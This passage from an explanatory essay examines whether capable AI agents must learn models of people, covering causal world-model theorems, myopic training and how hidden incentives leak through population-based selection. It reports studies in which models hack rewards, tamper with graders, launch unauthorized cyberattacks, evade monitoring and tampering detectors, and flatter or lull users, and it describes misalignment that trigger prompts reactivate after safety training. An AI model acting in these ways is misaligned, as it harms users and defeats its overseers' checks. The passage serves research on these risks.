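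In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Models trained on the filtered data would probably reason much worse about AI, making them less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to filter knowledge of human psychology out of a language model's training data. Researchers could start by removing documents about one well-defined persuasion technique, then measuring whether the model still uses it on simulated users susceptible to it.

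Paul Christiano also considered hiding information about people from AI systems, in his case to encourage honesty. For a system that learns to answer questions, predicting what a person would say might be easier than answering honestly. If the system knew too little about people to predict them, training might favour honesty. But in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he compared such plans to "security through obscurity", because they depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting more sophisticated. He thought moderate leaks might be tolerable, but they would make him quite uncomfortable.

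## Whether a capable optimizer rebuilds the excluded model

Hiding facts about people from a system works only as long as the system can't figure those facts out for itself. One argument that a capable system would figure them out has three premises:

1. The system's reward depends on people.
2. To do well at many goals, or under many conditions, a system needs a model of whatever affects its success.
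3. A model of how people affect reward can also show how to influence them.

If these premises hold, leaving a human model out of a system's code doesn't prevent the trained system from being able to manipulate people.

The adviser that learned by trial and error to lull its user doesn't establish this. It learned one method that its ratings rewarded, whereas the argument is that a competent enough system would also have learned about methods that nobody had rewarded.

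A designer can make the first premise false by choosing a task such as predicting protein shapes, but the premise holds for an adviser that learns from ratings. The second premise needs the most support, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two versions of it.

### Coping with changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on environment variables that affect one another. Someone then changes the environment through local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the others, such as by fixing its value. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of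 everything that affects the score.

A small invented case shows how decisions can reveal a model. An adviser chooses between a short answer and a long one. It earns a point for giving a tired user the short answer or an alert user the long one, but it can't see which she is. She is normally tired with probability t. Now suppose a night shift makes her tired with probability q and otherwise leaves her as she was. Her chance of being tired becomes

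q + (1 − q)t,

and the adviser should switch to short answers when this exceeds 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.375, then t must be 0.2. An observer can therefore work out how often she is tired from the adviser's choices alone. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to recover the causal graph and its probabilities.

Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem covers agents whose average score falls short of the best possible by up to δ. The reconstructed model is then approximate. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may miss weak causal links.

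A third theorem supports the argument's last premise by showing that anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find the best decisions for any objective defined on the same variables. For example, a model of how tiredness affects which answers help a user would also show when she is least likely to question an answer.

The theorems apply only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to contain less complete models. The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its score, which excludes an adviser whose answers change its user. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

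### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the world. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and n is called the goal's depth. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If it does so for all goals up to some depth n greater than 1, its behaviour determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

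|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the agent is an adviser whose soothing answers each lull an alert user with probability 0.7, and she always becomes alert again later. Its goal is to soothe her ten times and either lull her at most k times or lull her more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these options. A competent adviser picks "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, switching near k = 7. An observer who varied k could estimate the 0.7 from the switching point without looking inside the adviser.

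With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails at those goals.

The proof needs only a small set of these either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

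The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, that the world's rules don't change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. People don't fit these assumptions well. Nobody can observe a user's mood directly, and if Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories is permanent, no action leads back to his earlier state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Randomizing doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although its behaviour gives a less precise estimate of what it has learned.

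*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the less likely side a tenth of the time wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its bets, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. A small average shortfall therefore limits how often the agent can pick the less likely side when a bet has a clear favourite.

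Nayebi shows that when part of the state is hidden, an agent can do well on such bets only if its memory distinguishes between histories that lead to different outcomes. Suppose two conversations end with the same polite remark, but one has left the user less critical. An adviser that has to predict the user's next reaction accurately can't store both conversations in the same way.

### What competence does not require

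The theorems don't imply that every successful system contains a full model of its users. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals immediately after its first action, it can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about how likely each outcome is. For example, an adviser can know which of two replies is more likely to please a user without knowing how likely either is to please her.

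This gives some support to myopic training, which doesn't require a system to predict how a user will change over a long conversation. But an adviser can flatter someone who already likes flattery just by knowing which reply they would like better. The approval used in MONA can also reward a system for predicting later effects.

Optimizing a single long-term objective also requires less knowledge than pursuing many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 10 bits, just enough to record the better action in each state. An adviser trained only for high ratings could in principle store a list of effective replies instead of a general model of people. But a chatbot that handles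 thousands of kinds of requests is closer to the many-goal case.

Even agents with many goals can ignore some facts. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference. The bound from Richens and colleagues also allows large relative errors about rare events, so a competent agent might never learn about a weakness found in 2% of users. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did learn to exploit such a minority, but it earned higher ratings by doing so.

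Developers might also penalize an unwanted model. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) analyses an agent with a penalty on the computer memory its world model uses. The paper defines a model as benign if it doesn't represent the agent's actions as changing the outside world in ways that affect the reward for the current episode. It assumes that accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than benign ones. With a strong enough penalty, the agent then probably plans with a benign model. The definition covers only influence through the outside world, so the penalty wouldn't stop an agent from modelling a person who rates it directly.

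Some safeguards also need knowledge that competence does not require. Nayebi shows that an agent can perform perfectly on the test goals without revealing what would have happened to the same person under a different action. An adviser can lull a user if it knows what usually follows a soothing answer, but a path-specific planner needs to know what the user would have been like without that answer. So a system could become good at influencing people before its designer could extract the model needed to score that influence correctly.

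### Having a human model and being rewarded for using it

Richens and colleagues emphasize that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in an agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system can also plan with a human model without being rewarded for manipulation. For example, a myopic adviser might predict perfectly how lulling its user would raise her next rating, and still learn to inform her because it isn't rewarded for raising that rating.

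Myopic approval, decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and penalties on preference change are all meant to reduce the reward for influencing people, and none of them depends on the system being ignorant of people. The theorems are a more serious problem for designs that exclude human models, including those that filter training data, because the system could learn what the designer left out from ratings or conversations.

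Current language models seem able to represent the people and programs that judge them, so the more important question is what they do with that ability. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that modern agents often cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

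Removing the reward for influence can leave a system indifferent to influence. Suppose the adviser can give two answers that both earn a 5 in round one, but one of them also lulls the user. Myopic training gives the adviser no reason to prefer either answer. A slight preference for high future ratings, learned elsewhere, would make it choose the lulling one, and the immediate ratings would never correct that preference.

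A designer might use the theorems to test an adviser for this ability. Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents so that people can use them for safety. A designer could give the adviser either-or goals about simulated users' moods and check whether its choices match the true probabilities. The test would work only if the adviser accepted such goals and tried to achieve them. A match would show that the adviser could predict its effects on moods, but not that it would manipulate anyone when pursuing its ordinary goals.

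### Correlations that carry later rewards

A myopic algorithm can still learn to act for later rewards if its behaviour makes present rewards depend on past choices. Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a "unit test", a simple task that shows whether an algorithm pursues an incentive its designer meant to hide. In this test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

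| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, so a myopic agent should defect. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it gives up immediate reward to improve the situation at the next step, as lulling does.

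The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0, so its estimates included no future rewards. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the agent would estimate 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But it usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating can therefore equal or exceed its estimate for defecting. Decoupled approval Q-learning needed a correction for a similar reason.

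In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and in longer runs of 50,000 steps it kept cooperating. Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and with cooperation as its previous move. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that the failure is common.

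The same confusion could arise with an adviser that tended to lull the same users repeatedly. Those users' high ratings would come from earlier lulling, but training might credit the current soothing answers. Information can also leak through a signal that seems harmless. For example, the loan agent encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a frozen copy of the model rewarded it for doing so.

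### Selection among trained systems

Myopic training can also fail when developers choose among the systems it produces. Suppose a company trains 100 advisers only on immediate ratings, and one of them happens to lull its users. After each round of training, the company ranks the advisers by their total ratings over whole conversations and replaces the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20. The adviser that lulls users scores 13 and the others score 10, so the company copies it every time. The number of advisers that lull users doubles each round until it reaches 32, then grows by 20 a round. After nine rounds, all 100 do it, unless the myopic training in between undoes the habit.

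In rough outline, population-based training trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including all they have learned. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The learners form an inner loop, and the selection among them an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop to two unit tests. One was the prisoner's dilemma, this time with myopic policy-gradient learners instead of Q-learning. In the other, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. This added at least 0.5² = 0.25 to the current expected squared error but reduced later errors.

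Learners trained without the outer loop passed both tests and almost never pursued the hidden incentive. Learners trained with the outer loop and large populations often failed the tests. Larger populations made it more likely that some learner would find the unwanted strategy by chance, and frequent selection gave the outer loop more opportunities to spread it. The developers had changed how they selected learners, but not what counted as good performance.

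To see why this happened, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximize reward. Learners again became less myopic, but only when the outer loop counted reward from more than one step. Population-based training, by contrast, produced the unwanted behaviour even when it selected learners after every step. The researchers suggest that its outer loop also picked up the correlation between a learner's present and past actions, since learners that cooperate now probably cooperated a moment ago and are benefiting from it.

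They then tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If one adviser lulls a user, another adviser collects the benefit. The adviser that lulls her gets 4 points, then 5 from an informed user, for a total of 9. The adviser that replaces it first gets 5 for informing someone else, then 9 from the lulled user, for a total of 14. The company would therefore be less likely to copy the adviser that lulls.

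Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both tests, but learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Context swapping also worked with Q-learning, where no run ended with a mostly cooperative agent.

It didn't work in the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used. Selecting recommenders by accuracy made them learn faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and quickly narrowed the range of people who used the service. Selection caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy but more above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

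Context swapping had little effect on these changes because the copies of the environment diverged. A recommender that suited one group of users was then a poor fit for another. Real users differ from the start, and moving advisers between them would also remove the benefits of an adviser getting to know a user.

People can run an outer loop by hand. A company might train every version of a recommender on immediate clicks, then keep the version with the most engagement over a month. That choice would reward long-term influence even though the training didn't. The training rules Bengio and colleagues set for their predictor forbid this kind of choice.

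### Goals that carry over from other training

A safeguard that covers one stage of training doesn't control what a model learned at other stages. Even within a stage, the goal a model learns may differ from the one its developers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An adviser that earns high ratings by informing people might learn to inform them or to seek high ratings, and the two goals could produce the same behavior until it had a chance to earn a high rating by falsely reassuring someone.

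A 2026 Anthropic experiment shows how a goal can spread to new situations. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments from its own production training that it knew were open to reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, pursued reward by harmful means in other simulated tests. It tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests with no clear grader. An adviser whose users rate its answers always has a grader, so its situation could be more like the tests where Hacker-Opus misbehaved.

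Evidence from outside deliberate experiments supports the same conclusion. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in August 2026, METR found that OpenAI's agents in the incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

Further training may hide a learned tendency without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws. Such models can also start to lie or give dangerous advice on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The experiments tested whether harmless training data prevents this.

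In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. They then asked the models ordinary questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table's figures with the instruction are for mixtures containing 20% insecure code, while those without it are upper limits for all mixtures containing up to 90%.

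| Model | Harmful answers, no coding instruction | Harmful answers, coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Even after 10,000 conversations, models could pass the standard tests and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembled the earlier coding tasks.

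Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. This kept models from misbehaving on standard tests, but statements similar to the one used in training triggered harmful answers, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

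The paper also discusses a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on how misalignment can generalize from reward hacking. A model in that study still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

These results suggest that MONA could appear to succeed when it has failed. Suppose an adviser first learned to flatter simulated users for high ratings, and its developers then retrained it with myopic approval. It might behave well in their tests but start flattering users again when a conversation resembled its earlier training. The clean test results could give the developers false confidence, as with the agent that learned to evade a tampering detector.

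The evidence for this is indirect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate examples from small, artificial datasets, whereas MONA uses reinforcement learning. Their remedies also reduced harmful behaviour even when the triggers were present. Nobody appears to have tested whether a habit of manipulating people survives MONA training.

### When unrewarded behaviour stays unlearned

The case for incentive-based designs is that training mostly produces behaviour that earns reward. In the unit tests, learners without an outer loop almost always ignored the hidden incentive. The Q-learning agent became cooperative only with a special start. Hacker-Opus pursued reward aggressively where it could identify a grader, but not everywhere. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, MONA also removed the agent's initial habit of blocking the camera.

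As Farquhar and colleagues argued, an agent is also unlikely to find a long manipulative plan by luck. The theorems don't contradict this, because they show that competent agents have certain information, not that the agents carry out every plan it makes possible.

This reasoning is strongest for an agent that starts from scratch and learns only from one well-designed reward. Language models are first trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes many complete examples of flattery, persuasion and deceit. They don't need to discover these strategies by chance, and a few words in a prompt may be enough to bring one out. Safety training can make the strategies rarer, but myopic training does little to correct a strategy that doesn't reduce immediate reward.

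Researchers could therefore test directly whether a strategy has to lower the immediate rating before retraining removes it. They could teach a chatbot to lull simulated users, then retrain copies of it with myopic approval. Lulling would lower the rating by a point for some copies and leave it unchanged for others. If the habit disappeared only in the first group, developers would need to give overseers a reason to mark it down. If it disappeared in both groups but returned when a prompt resembled the original training, changing the incentive would not be enough to remove it.
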